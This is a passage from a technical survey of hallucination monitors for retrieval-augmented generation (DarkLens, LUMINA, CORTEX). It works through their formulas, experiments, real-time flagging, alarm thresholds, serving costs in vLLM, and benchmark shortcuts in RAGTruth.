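DarkLens keeps ReDeEP's parametric knowledge score but replaces its context score with one that needs no attention weights. The new score relies on directions in the hidden state that hardly affect the output logits.

To find them, Kuleshova and colleagues apply a singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix. This gives a set of perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix stretches a vector in that direction. A change of length 1 in a direction with a singular value of 0.1 changes the logits by a vector of length only 0.1. The "dark space" consists of the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values, or 205 directions in a model whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers. The Dark Matter Ratio is the length of the part of the hidden state that lies in this space, divided by the length of the whole state:

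Dark Matter Ratio = |dark part of h| / |h|

If a hidden state has length 10 and its dark part has length 6, the ratio is 0.6. The remaining, visible part has length 8, since the two parts are perpendicular.

Later attention heads and feed-forward layers can read directions that barely affect the next token directly, so a model could use these directions for intermediate work with the document. The entropy neurons that Tighidet and colleagues found to suppress copying also use such directions, but in the last layer. Kuleshova and colleagues found that, in earlier layers, the dark part supports copying.

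Their first experiment used strings of 64 random tokens followed by an exact repetition. A language model normally predicts the second half almost perfectly by copying the first. The researchers swapped the dark parts of the hidden states between different strings, in four consecutive layers at a time. In Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell almost to zero when the first of the four layers was between layers 4 and 20. As a control, they swapped parts from the middle of the range of singular values, choosing enough directions to harm the prediction of ordinary text as much as swapping the dark parts did. This left copying largely intact.

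The second experiment used real questions. In NQ-Swap, a passage contains a substituted answer, such as that Gyanendra of Nepal played Crocodile Dundee. ConflictQA is similar. Three other question sets ask for simple facts without a passage, such as whether Tokyo is in Japan. This time, the researchers shuffled the dark parts between token positions in layers 20 to 23. For NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, the table gives the share of questions on which the model preferred the answer in the passage to the one it had learned in training. For the simple facts, it gives the share on which the model preferred the true answer to the false one.

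| Model and questions | Unaltered | Control directions shuffled | Dark parts shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, simple facts (three sets) | 0.95–1.00 | 0.80–0.83 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ConflictQA | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, simple facts (three sets) | 0.95–1.00 | 0.95–1.00 | 0.94–1.00 |

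For Qwen3-8B, this is some of the best causal evidence for any of these monitors. The control shuffle hardly affected NQ-Swap, so the drop to 0.22 does not come only from shuffling positions doing more harm in a long passage than in a short question. The effect on Llama-3.1-8B is much weaker.

The shuffle made the answer learned in training and an unrelated but plausible name more likely by almost the same amount, so it did not push the model towards its memory in particular. The dark part seems to help the model use the context, and without it the model falls back on whatever sounds plausible.

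These experiments don't directly test the monitor's measure, because shuffling changes the content of the dark part, while the Dark Matter Ratio measures only its length. A third experiment partly addresses this by changing the length. Enlarging the dark part at the expense of the visible part made both models follow the passage more often, and shrinking it made them follow it less often. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gain peaked at a modest enlargement and then declined.

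DarkLens subtracts the Dark Matter Ratio at one layer, usually about 80% of the way through the model, from the parametric knowledge scores. Its AUROC for whole answers ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 across three datasets and six models. The dark directions seem to matter. For Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth's questions, the ratio alone scored 0.72, compared with 0.50 when it was computed for middle directions and 0.52 for random ones. On those questions, adding the parametric knowledge scores did not improve the result for any of the three models tested. Adding them helped more on one-sentence summaries, raising Llama-3.1-8B's score from 0.61 to 0.65.

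Both halves of DarkLens, like entropy, are fixed before the program picks a token, so DarkLens can mark a step as risky but cannot distinguish "5" from "6" at that step.

### LUMINA

*LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) tests more directly whether the document matters by changing it. It runs the model twice over the same answer, once with the real document and once with an unrelated one from another example. If the model is using the clinic's page to write "6", its prediction should change when an unrelated document replaces the page.

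They compare the two predictions with a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. It takes into account how similar the tokens are, using their embeddings (vectors that represent the tokens of the vocabulary). For the version they use by default, the formula simplifies to this:

context reliance = ½ × |average embedding with the real document − average embedding with the other document|²

Each average weights the tokens' embeddings, scaled to length 1, by the tokens' probabilities. Suppose the model gives "6" a probability of 0.9 with the clinic's page and 0.3 with the unrelated article, and "5" gets the rest. If the embeddings of "5" and "6" have a cosine of 0.8, context reliance is 0.07. If the cosine were 0.2, the same shift in probability would give 0.29. LUMINA may therefore underestimate the influence of a document that only changes which of two numbers the model favors, though Yeh and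 colleagues did not test this.

To measure memory reliance, LUMINA tracks how late the model settles on its prediction. After each layer l, it computes the probability that the layer would give to the model's eventual top token, p(l), and the entropy of the layer's whole distribution, H(l). Then:

memory reliance = sum of l × (1 − p(l)/p(final)) / sum of l/H(l)

The program caps the ratio p(l)/p(final) at 1. If a four-layer model ends with a probability of 0.8 for "5" and its first three layers give 0, 0.2 and 0.6, the upper sum is 3.25. If those layers instead give 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, the upper sum is 0.75. In theory, a model that settles late is still adding stored knowledge, but it might also be working out what the document implies.

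The lower sum makes the score partly a measure of uncertainty, because doubling the entropy at every layer doubles the score. When Yeh and colleagues kept only the entropy part, AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 to 0.86 for the full formula.

LUMINA also adjusts the score for the chosen token by multiplying memory reliance by that token's probability divided by the top token's. Suppose "6" is correct and has a probability of 0.55, but sampling picks "5", which has a probability of 0.30. The multiplier is 0.30/0.55, or about 0.55, for "5" and 1 for "6". Context reliance is the same for both, so LUMINA gives the wrong token a lower suspicion score than the right one.

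Unlike Sun and colleagues, they tested whether the two scores measure what their names suggest. They derived four predictions:

- Context reliance should be higher with a retrieved document than without one.
- It should be higher in summaries than in answers to questions.
- Memory reliance should be higher without a document than with one.
- It should be higher when the model describes a restaurant from a record than when it summarises.

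All four predictions held for all four models, with p-values below 0.001. But with more than 65,000 tokens, even a tiny difference is statistically significant. For Mistral-7B, the second prediction had a t-statistic of 6.2, which corresponds to a difference of only about a twentieth of a standard deviation if the two groups were about equal in size. The two comparisons with and without a document gave much larger differences. These show that the scores respond to the presence of a document, which is necessary, but not whether the scores identify the source of a particular token.

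In the paper's own tests on RAGTruth, LUMINA had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.86, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for ReDeEP. Kuleshova and colleagues later compared the monitors on single tasks and got lower figures. The table also includes MaxProb, the simple probability score described earlier, for comparison.

| Task and model | DarkLens | ReDeEP | LUMINA | MaxProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
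| Questions, Llama-2-7B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Questions, Llama-2-13B | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| News summaries, Mistral-7B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| News summaries, Llama-2-7B | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| News summaries, Llama-2-13B | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| One-sentence summaries, six models | 0.65–0.71 | 0.60–0.69 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.53–0.63 |

Mixing the tasks probably explains part of the difference. RAGTruth's restaurant descriptions contain errors more often than its other answers and, according to the fourth prediction above, also get higher memory scores than summaries. A monitor can therefore raise its AUROC on the mixed data just by recognising the task. Yeh and colleagues recommend evaluating each task separately.

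DarkLens usually leads in this table, but it beats MaxProb on questions by 0.02 to 0.05, about as much as scores vary between runs. DarkLens and ReDeEP also had an advantage over LUMINA, because the researchers used labelled answers to choose settings for those two methods but ran LUMINA with fixed settings.

### CORTEX

ReDeEP, DarkLens and LUMINA produce a score for each token, but their main tests average these scores over an answer. CORTEX, the monitor by Furumai and colleagues, aims at the tokens themselves. It gives a finished answer to a reader model twice, once after the question and the document and once after the question alone. For each answer token i, it subtracts one final-layer hidden state from the other:

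Δ(i) = state with the document − state without the document

This avoids having to decide in advance which heads or layers represent memory. The difference includes everything the document changes in how the reader model processes that token.

A small difference does not always mean that the document fails to support the token, however. In the answer "It closes at 6 pm, so arrive before 6", the second "6" follows from the first. Since the answer is present in both runs, the reader model can predict the second "6" without the document. CORTEX therefore estimates how much of the document's influence reaches a token through earlier answer tokens, by adding up their differences in proportion to the attention they receive. It then subtracts this inherited influence:

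inherited(i) = sum over earlier answer tokens j of attention from i to j × Δ(j)

residual(i) = Δ(i) − inherited(i)

A small neural network receives Δ(i) and the residual and learns from labelled tokens to estimate the probability of an error.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. Each token below gives half its attention to one earlier answer token and the rest to the prompt, which is not included in the sum. The first "6" and the "5" attend to "closes", with a difference of (0.4, 0.2). The second "6" attends to the first "6". "Free" attends to "has", with a difference of (0.1, 0.2).

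| Token | With document | Without document | Δ | Inherited | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first "6" | (3.0, 1.5) | (1.0, 0.5) | (2.0, 1.0) | (0.2, 0.1) | (1.8, 0.9) |
| "5" instead of the first "6" | (0.5, 2.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (−1.0, 2.0) | (0.2, 0.1) | (−1.2, 1.9) |
| second "6" | (1.2, 0.6) | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.1) | (1.0, 0.5) | (−0.8, −0.4) |
| "free" | (1.2, 0.6) | (1.0, 0.5) | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.1) | (0.15, 0) |

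The second "6" and "free" have identical differences but clearly different residuals, so the classifier can learn to flag only "free". The first two rows show why CORTEX uses whole vectors and not just their lengths. A document can change the state of a token it contradicts as much as the state of one it supports. In these two rows, both differences have length 2.24, and only their directions distinguish the "5" from the "6".

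An answer fragment that relies on earlier answer text may not be supported by the prompt. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) traced each fragment of an answer back to the text that influenced it and found that inconsistent fragments depended more on the earlier answer and less on the context. CORTEX partly accounts for this, because an earlier token passes on only as much influence as it received from the document.

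Furumai and colleagues added the components one at a time, using RAGTruth's questions and Qwen3-8B as the reader model. The last step is a smoothing procedure that favours runs of tokens with the same label.

| Features | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference only | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Difference and residual | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Difference, residual and smoothing | 0.59 | 0.94 |

With three reader models, the full version of CORTEX had an average precision of 0.55 to 0.59, compared with 0.42 to 0.46 for RAGLens and 0.39 to 0.42 for SAPLMA. Much of that lead came from the smoothing. When the baselines used it too, RAGLens's average precision rose to 0.51–0.53, and its AUROC was about the same as CORTEX's. On HalluRAG, which labels whole sentences, the smoothed RAGLens had a higher average precision than CORTEX with two of the three reader models.

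Comparing runs with and without the document still seems to help. Before any smoothing, CORTEX's average precision on RAGTruth was 0.06 to 0.09 higher than RAGLens's. But the ablation starts from the difference between the two runs' hidden states and doesn't include a classifier that takes both states as separate inputs, so it can't show whether subtraction is the best way to use the second run.

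### Costs and assumptions

| Monitor | Runs of the model | Internal states it needs | Labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | one | attention weights and hidden states | to choose heads, layers and weights |
| DarkLens | one | hidden states | to choose layers, number of directions and weights |
| LUMINA | two | hidden states and output probabilities | none |
| CORTEX | two | final hidden states and attention weights | to train the classifier (4,530 RAGTruth answers) |

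Methods that need more runs are not always slower. In Yeh and colleagues' measurements, LUMINA took 0.54 to 0.88 seconds per answer and ReDeEP took 0.72 to 1.17. ReDeEP probably took longer because it has to store the attention weights for every layer and apply the unembedding matrix twice per layer. DarkLens needs neither the attention weights nor a second run, so it is the easiest of the four to combine with fast inference software.

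ReDeEP and LUMINA both assume that the document is relevant, correct and sufficient to answer the question. LUMINA tolerated some damage to this assumption. Removing up to 30% of the document's sentences made little difference for three of four models, though Llama-2-13B's area under the precision-recall curve fell by more than 0.1. Documents that simply lack the answer are a bigger problem. A faithful model then has to say that it cannot answer, and a reply like that owes little to the document's content. In a sample of 50 false alarms by LUMINA, GPT-5 attributed 24% to poor documents, and some of the replies in such cases were refusals of this kind. (It attributed another 32% to wrong labels in the dataset.)

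### When memory and the document agree

Suppose the model learned in training that the clinic closes at 6 pm, and the page in the prompt gives the same time. The model writes "6", which is faithful to the page. It assigns "6" a probability of 0.95 with the page in the prompt and 0.90 with an unrelated article instead. Because these probabilities are so similar, LUMINA's context reliance is close to zero, as it would be for a made-up time.

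CORTEX has the same difficulty. In the two-number example, the state of such a "6" might be (3.0, 1.5) with the document and (2.8, 1.4) without it. The difference is (0.2, 0.1), the same as for "free", and subtracting the (0.2, 0.1) inherited from "closes" leaves a residual of zero. With the document, the state is (3.0, 1.5) for "6" and (1.2, 0.6) for "free", but subtracting the state without the document discards that information. Giving the classifier the state with the document as well might help.

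ReDeEP and DarkLens do not remove the document, so agreement affects them only if it raises their memory scores. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025) gives a reason to expect that it does. Earlier work had represented the conflict between memory and context as a position along a single direction in the hidden state. More of one source then means less of the other, so a single direction cannot represent a token that both sources support. Islam and colleagues instead learned two perpendicular directions, one for each source, and measured how far the hidden states extend along each.

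They found that hidden states aligned more with the context direction when the two sources conflicted, and more with the memory direction when they agreed. Inconsistent text also aligned strongly with the memory direction. A token with high memory reliance may therefore be an error, or it may be one on which the document and the model's training agree. Their two-direction method does not fully solve this problem because it reports each source's share of the total, so a token with strong support from both sources and one with weak support from both would each get shares of one half.

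Sun and colleagues, however, have some evidence that ReDeEP does not routinely confuse errors with faithful answers that the model already knew. They selected faithful answers that Llama-2-7B could also give correctly without any document, and these had higher context scores and lower parametric knowledge scores than answers with errors. To settle the matter, a study would need to compare faithful tokens that the model could have produced from memory with faithful tokens that it could not. None of the four monitors' papers reports false alarms separately for these groups. Ridder and colleagues' questions about events after the models' training would largely avoid the problem, but RAGTruth's everyday questions do not.

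The opposite failure occurs when a model relies heavily on the document but misreports it. Yeh and colleagues found that LUMINA often misses errors in summaries because most of a summary comes from the source, which keeps the average suspicion score low. GPT-5 put 64% of 50 missed errors in this category. Scoring tokens individually would avoid the averaging but would not help with an error like the ultrasound recommendation in RAGTruth. Both numbers in the incorrect range came from the passage, so a monitor that measures reliance on the context could rate them as well-grounded.

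## Can a token be flagged at the moment it is produced?

A monitor that scores each token separately can still be too late to keep an error from the reader. CORTEX, for example, scores each token, but Furumai and colleagues run it on finished answers. To flag the "5" in "It closes at 5 pm" as the model writes it, a monitor cannot use the "pm" or anything after it.

### When each score becomes available

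Once the program has picked "5" to follow "It closes at", the model has to process "5" before the program can pick "pm".

Many probes read the hidden state of "5" itself, which the model computes one step after producing the token. The flag therefore comes one step late, but the probe doesn't need an extra run of the model, because the model has to take that step anyway. A service can display each token one step late so that the probe flags the "5" before the reader sees it.

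| Earliest score for "5" | Monitors | What the score cannot reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer begins | probes on the hidden states of the prompt | which word will be wrong |
| Just before the program picks "5" | entropy, DarkLens, lookback ratios for a single step | whether the program picks "5" or "6" |
| When the program picks "5" | probability of the chosen token, LUMINA | how the model processes "5" |
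| One step later | probes on the hidden state of "5", RAUQ's confidence for each token, CORTEX without smoothing | "pm" and all later words |
| At the end of the answer | CORTEX with smoothing, Ogasa and Arase's attention monitor, RAGLens | nothing in the answer |

CORTEX is designed to score finished answers, but most of its steps could run during generation. A token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so the differences and residuals that CORTEX computes don't change as the answer continues. A service could run a model with and without the document side by side and score each token one step after generating it. Only the final smoothing needs later tokens, and CORTEX keeps most of its average precision without that step.

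Kuleshova and colleagues consider DarkLens suitable for real-time use because it needs only one pass. But they tested only its average score over finished answers, which does not show whether the score rises at the wrong word.

Some monitors estimate the risk of error before the model starts answering. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026) trained probes on the prompt's hidden states to predict how often a model would answer wrongly. They sampled ten answers to each question and used the share of wrong ones as the training target. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the AUROC of the best pre-generation score was 0.005 to 0.108 lower than that of the best post-generation score, depending on the model. On HotpotQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, the gap reached 0.139.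 Much of the risk can therefore be detected before generation, at least for short answers, but such a probe cannot identify which token will be wrong.

### The first token of a span

Snel and Oh confirmed that low confidence is most informative at the first token of an inconsistent span, using RAGTruth's answers from four open models. They ran the answers through the models again to recover the probabilities, then compared the tokens at each position within a span with consistent tokens. Entropy had an AUROC close to 0.8 at the first position for all four models. At later positions, none of the signals they tried had an AUROC much above 0.5.

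This could explain why token probabilities did little better than guessing in the test by Frasca and colleagues. The AUROC for all inconsistent tokens is the average of the AUROCs for the separate positions, weighted by how many tokens each position has. If every span had seven tokens, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the first and 0.52 for the other six, the total would be

(0.80 + 6 × 0.52) / 7 = 0.56

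A useful warning at the start of each span nearly disappears in the average.

The figure of 0.8 probably overstates how well entropy would work as an alarm. Snel and Oh found that the AUROC for first tokens varied a lot from one answer to the next, and a monitor in use has only one answer to work with. Spans also often begin with a number or a name, and a model is less certain about those than about words such as "at", even when it is faithful. Snel and Oh grouped the consistent tokens by position but not by type, so some of the 0.8 may come from detecting words that are hard to predict rather than words that conflict with the prompt.

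A measurement by Itkin supports the same conclusion. He computed entropy around the start of 1,136 spans with TinyLlama, a small model that had not written any of the answers. Entropy rose from 1.18 just before the span to 1.66 at its first word. TinyLlama's entropy cannot reflect the generator's uncertainty, so at least part of such a jump must come from the text itself.

Finding the exact start of a span remains difficult. Itkin also tested how often detectors could locate the start to within three words. The detector with the best F1 found 52% of the starts, but only 15% of the starts it flagged were real. It used inputs from the text and from outside models, so a monitor with access to the generator's internal states might do better or worse.

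### Using neighbouring tokens

Because the later tokens of a span give a weak signal on their own, it makes sense to judge them partly by their neighbours. In RAGTruth, the chance that a word is inconsistent is 0.902 after an inconsistent word (persistence) and 0.006 after a consistent one (onset). Single words make up 10.5% of spans, and 9.2% of spans have more than 20 words. Itkin calculated that knowing the preceding word's label removes 76% of the uncertainty about the current word's label, and knowing the labels on both sides removes 91%. A monitor gains less because it has only uncertain scores for the neighbours, not their labels.

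CORTEX uses neighbours through the forward-backward algorithm, a standard method for inferring a sequence of hidden labels from noisy evidence. Let s(i) be the raw score of token i, and let p be the assumed probability that two neighbouring tokens have the same label. The forward half works from left to right and computes two numbers for each token, one for each possible label:

F(i, inconsistent) = s(i) × [p × F(i−1, inconsistent) + (1 − p) × F(i−1, consistent)]

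F(i, consistent) = (1 − s(i)) × [p × F(i−1, consistent) + (1 − p) × F(i−1, inconsistent)]

These numbers combine the scores of token i and everything before it. The backward half does the same for everything after it:

B(i, inconsistent) = p × s(i+1) × B(i+1, inconsistent) + (1 − p) × (1 − s(i+1)) × B(i+1, consistent)

The formula for the consistent label swaps p and 1 − p. Multiplying F by B for each label and dividing by the sum of the two products gives the smoothed score. The backward half starts at the last token, where B is 1 for both labels, so it cannot begin until the answer is complete.

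An online monitor can keep the forward half. With Itkin's two probabilities, it updates its running estimate at each word as follows:

prior = 0.902 × previous estimate + 0.006 × (1 − previous estimate)

new odds = prior / (1 − prior) × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the monitor's reading would be if the word were inconsistent than if it were consistent. Suppose the ratio is 3. Inside a span, where the previous estimate might be, say, 0.5, the prior is 0.454 and the new estimate is 0.71, which would support an alarm. At the start of a span, where the previous estimate might be 0.01, the prior is 0.015 and the same reading raises the estimate to only 0.04.

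Suppose the clinic answer ends with the unsupported words "free parking for patients", the estimate before "free" is 0.01, and each of the four words gives a likelihood ratio of 3.

| | free | parking | for | patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward half only | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Forward and backward halves | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

With the forward half alone, the estimate passes 0.5 only at the last word. The backward half raises the score of "free" from 0.04 to 0.44, but by then the reader has seen the whole phrase. To pass 0.5 immediately at "free", the monitor would need a reading about 66 times likelier under inconsistency. (The example also treats the four readings as independent evidence. In practice they overlap, so the estimate should rise even more slowly.)

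The forward half is more helpful once the estimate is high. With no further evidence either way, an estimate of 0.80 falls to 0.72, 0.65, 0.59 and 0.54 over the next four words. This gradual decline suits the pattern that Snel and Oh found, because a strong warning at the first token can keep the alarm on through later tokens that look normal. However, the alarm may also stay on for a word or two after the span has ended.

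CORTEX assumes much longer runs than these. For token-level detection, Furumai and colleagues set the persistence p to 0.993 for both labels, which gives runs of 143 tokens on average. A persistence of 0.902 gives runs of about ten words. Average precision hardly changed for values of p around 0.99. In one of their examples, though, the smoothing merged several separate errors into one long span that included faithful words.

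Itkin's results give a rough idea of how much worse a detector performs without the later words. When the network processed each answer only from left to right instead of in both directions, its AUROC fell from 0.840 to 0.802 and its average precision from 0.282 to 0.217. The loss could be larger for a monitor that runs during generation, because the left-to-right network's inputs still included each word's relative position in the finished answer and a comparison of the whole sentence with the source, both of which depend on later words. Itkin leaves detection during generation to future work.

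### Choosing an alarm threshold

Suppose the alarm from the earlier example still catches 80% of inconsistent words but wrongly flags only 5% of consistent ones instead of 10%. If 5.6% of words are inconsistent, as in RAGTruth, it flags 45 inconsistent and 47 consistent words in every 1,000, so about half of its flags are still false.

Wrongly flagging 5% of consistent words might be acceptable if the alarm only underlines words for a reader to check, but not if each alarm interrupts the model. RAGTruth's answers average about 129 words, so an error-free answer of that length would set off six or seven false alarms. If false alarms occurred independently, 99.9% of such answers would have at least one. To reduce that to 10%, the alarm could wrongly flag only about 0.08% of consistent words, and it would then miss many more errors. Real false alarms probably come in clumps, so more answers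 would have none, but a 5% rate would still be far too high.

The best threshold depends on the costs of the two kinds of mistake. If the score is a true probability, the expected cost is lowest when the monitor flags every word whose score exceeds

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed error)

If a missed error is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.2. In the parking example, the forward-only estimate passes 0.2 at "for", one word before it passes 0.5. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed error, the threshold is 0.8, and the monitor never flags the phrase.

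Raw scores often overstate the probability of error because training gives the rare errors extra weight. Designers can correct this by fitting a curve on separate labelled data. Badu (2026) did this in *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* for a monitor of factual errors that tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer. The correction reduced the average gap between predicted risk and observed error rate from 0.142 to 0.031. It applied to scores for whole answers, so a token monitor would need its own.

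### Computing costs

Hidden states take up a lot of space only if they are saved. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, saved the states of Llama-2-7B at all 32 layers for up to 96 tokens per answer. With 4,096 numbers per state and two bytes per number, that comes to 25 MB per answer, or nearly 380 GB for their 15,000 answers. An online probe that reads one layer can discard each state after scoring it, so it needs only 8 KB at a time.

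Attention weights are a bigger problem. When Llama-2-7B generates a token after 2,000 others, its 1,024 heads compute about two million weights, which would take 4 MB at two bytes each. A post hoc monitor that uses the weights between all 2,000 positions needs about 8 GB. Lookback Lens, ReDeEP, CHARM and CORTEX all need at least some of these weights, which FlashAttention never stores. A service would therefore have to use slower code or modify FlashAttention to keep the numbers the detector needs.

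A second pass is much faster once the answer is complete, because the model can process all the tokens at once instead of one by one. On a single A100 graphics processor, Furumai and colleagues needed about 20 minutes to extract the features for 5,934 RAGTruth answers, train the classifier and evaluate it, or roughly 0.2 seconds per answer. To flag each token as it is produced, the model would have to process a second copy of the conversation, with the document removed or replaced, for every token it writes.

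The next table gives measured running times for several detectors. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced MIND, an early hidden-state detector, in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*. They trained it on Wikipedia articles cut off just before a name, and labelled each example by whether the model continued with the right name. MIND and PoP target factual errors, but their times are still relevant here because a probe's running time depends on what it reads, not on how its training data was labelled.

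| Source and model | Generation alone | Hidden-state detector | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 1.52 s per answer | MIND: 0.05 s more | GPT-4 as a judge: 4.29 s more; comparing several sampled answers: 15 to 27 s more |
| Badu, Llama-3-8B | 24.1 ms per token | PoP: 24.4 ms in total | separate entailment model: 48.2 ms in total; semantic entropy with five answers: 120.5 ms in total |
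| Salehmohamed and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | about 4.3 s per answer | five probes: 1.6 to 6.7 ms more | not measured |

Hidden-state probes added at most about 3% to the running time in these tests. The alternatives at least doubled it, which nearly rules them out for checking every token.

### Running a monitor in a live service

Research code usually runs one conversation at a time, but serving software such as vLLM processes many users' requests together in a single run of the model, and the mix of requests changes at every step. A monitor therefore has to match each hidden state to the right user and token. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that does this for probes supplied by the library's users.

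A probe can run inline, which means that generation waits for its verdict. The added time per step is approximately

number of states read × (time to copy one state + time to score it)

If a probe reads three layers, and each state takes 0.1 ms to copy and 0.5 ms to score, it adds 1.8 ms, or 7.5% of a 24 ms step. The operator can set a time limit and decide whether generation continues or stops when the probe exceeds it. Alternatively, the probe can run alongside generation without delaying it. If it falls behind, the library by default discards the oldest waiting states, so a monitor that relies on the first token of each span could lose the state it needs.

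Even an inline probe cannot stop vLLM instantly. vLLM schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so the model generates at least one more token after the one that triggered the alarm, and possibly a few more under heavy load. Making vLLM wait for a slow probe delays every request in the batch. The detector may also need time. PoP's score crossed its alarm threshold an average of 1.2 tokens after a factual error began. If cancellation takes one more token, a service that always held back the last three tokens would usually hide the error, but this would add about 73 ms of delay at PoP's speed.

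A monitor can also fail without any visible sign. In vLLM's version of Llama, each layer returns its feed-forward output separately from the sum that makes up the rest of the hidden state. Code that reads only the feed-forward output gives the probe the wrong vector, but the probe still returns a score. Khatri's library avoids this by adding the two. Smaller numerical differences seem less worrying. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes and found that those reading the prompt still worked when batch size or numerical precision changed between training and use. Probes that read generated tokens would need a similar test.

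Companies already use activation monitors in production, but the documented cases concern misuse, not faithfulness. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that informed Google DeepMind's deployment of misuse probes in Gemini. The probes check whether a user's prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. They score the prompt as a whole and do not examine the answer.

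Parts of the design would carry over to detecting unfaithful tokens. When choosing thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless prompts unrelated to cybersecurity. They also tested a system with two thresholds. It uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high, and sends the remaining prompts, about 8%, to a language model. This system made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the language model's cost, although the error bars were wide.

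Kramár and colleagues had the most difficulty with long prompts, which are also typical of retrieval-augmented generation. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Probes that take a weighted average over all tokens, as Miftakhova and Zaytsev's do, raised too many false alarms, and averaging can also dilute a signal that comes from a small part of the text. Kramár and colleagues got better results by using the highest-scoring token or short window instead of an average.

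## How accurate are the monitors, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Researchers usually test these monitors on different answers, with different reader models and against different rival methods, so scores from separate papers are rarely comparable. Two papers, one by Furumai and colleagues and one by Ridder and colleagues, come closest to a fair comparison because each reports results for several monitors on the test answers to RAGTruth's questions. The table gives AUROCs, and the ranges cover three reader models.

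| Monitor | Did it learn from RAGTruth? | Single tokens | Whole answers | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORTEX | yes | 0.92–0.94 | 0.89–0.91 | Furumai and colleagues |
| RAGLens | yes | 0.89–0.91 | 0.88–0.90 | Furumai and colleagues |
| SAPLMA | yes | 0.88–0.89 | 0.81–0.89 | Furumai and colleagues |
| Lookback Lens | yes | 0.85 | 0.88 | Ridder and colleagues |
| HaloScope | yes, without labels | 0.56 | 0.54 | Ridder and colleagues |
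| ICR Probe | yes | 0.51–0.54 | 0.35–0.62 | Furumai and colleagues |
| RAGognizer | no, from its own dataset | 0.90 | 0.87 | Ridder and colleagues |
| Obeso and colleagues' entity probe | no, from facts checked on the web | 0.70 | 0.78 | Ridder and colleagues |
| Semantic entropy | no training | – | 0.68 | Ridder and colleagues |
| Token likelihood | no training | 0.47 | 0.52–0.61 | Furumai and colleagues |
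| Token likelihood (as perplexity) | no training | 0.65 | – | Ridder and colleagues |

Most monitors that learn from labelled errors score far above those that do not. CORTEX scores highest on single tokens, but only slightly higher than RAGLens on whole answers. On the HalluRAG dataset, SAPLMA, RAGLens and CORTEX all score between 0.84 and 0.89 on whole answers.

The last two rows show how much the set-up matters. Perplexity and likelihood rank single tokens in the same order, yet one paper reports 0.65 and the other 0.47. The papers use different reader models, and Ridder and colleagues may have averaged over neighbouring tokens, but neither paper gives enough detail to explain the gap.

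### Shortcuts in RAGTruth

Both papers used only RAGTruth's questions, so a monitor could not raise its score just by recognising the task, as it can on the whole corpus. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested this shortcut with a "naïve classifier" that flags every restaurant description and nothing else. On Llama-2-7B's answers, its AUROC was 0.71, compared with 0.70 for SAPLMA and 0.73 for ReDeEP. On Llama-2-13B's answers, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.80 for SAPLMA and 0.82 for ReDeEP.

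When Dubanowska and colleagues tested ReDeEP on each task separately, it scored 0.64 on Llama-2-7B's answers to questions, 0.58 on its summaries and 0.40 on its restaurant descriptions. The combined score was higher, at 0.73, partly because recognising the task helps. The task is easy to identify from the hidden states, and a linear probe on Llama-2-7B's last layer identified the restaurant prompts perfectly.

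A similar shortcut remains among the questions: a monitor could predict errors by recognizing which model wrote each answer. Llama-2-7B made errors in about half of its answers, and GPT-4 in only about 5%. Based on Niu and colleagues' counts for all six models, a monitor that scored each answer only by its model's error rate would reach an AUROC of 0.73. Models differ in phrasing, length and layout, so a classifier trained on thousands of their answers could well learn to tell them apart. Furumai and colleagues do not give separate scores for each model's answers, so it is not known whether SAPLMA, RAGLens or CORTEX does this.

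Dubanowska and colleagues tested one generator at a time, so a detector could not score well just by recognizing which model wrote the answer. Under this test, SAPLMA scored 0.57 on Llama-2-7B's answers to questions and 0.89 on Mistral-7B's. It can therefore work well without that shortcut, but not for every model.

### PARALLAX

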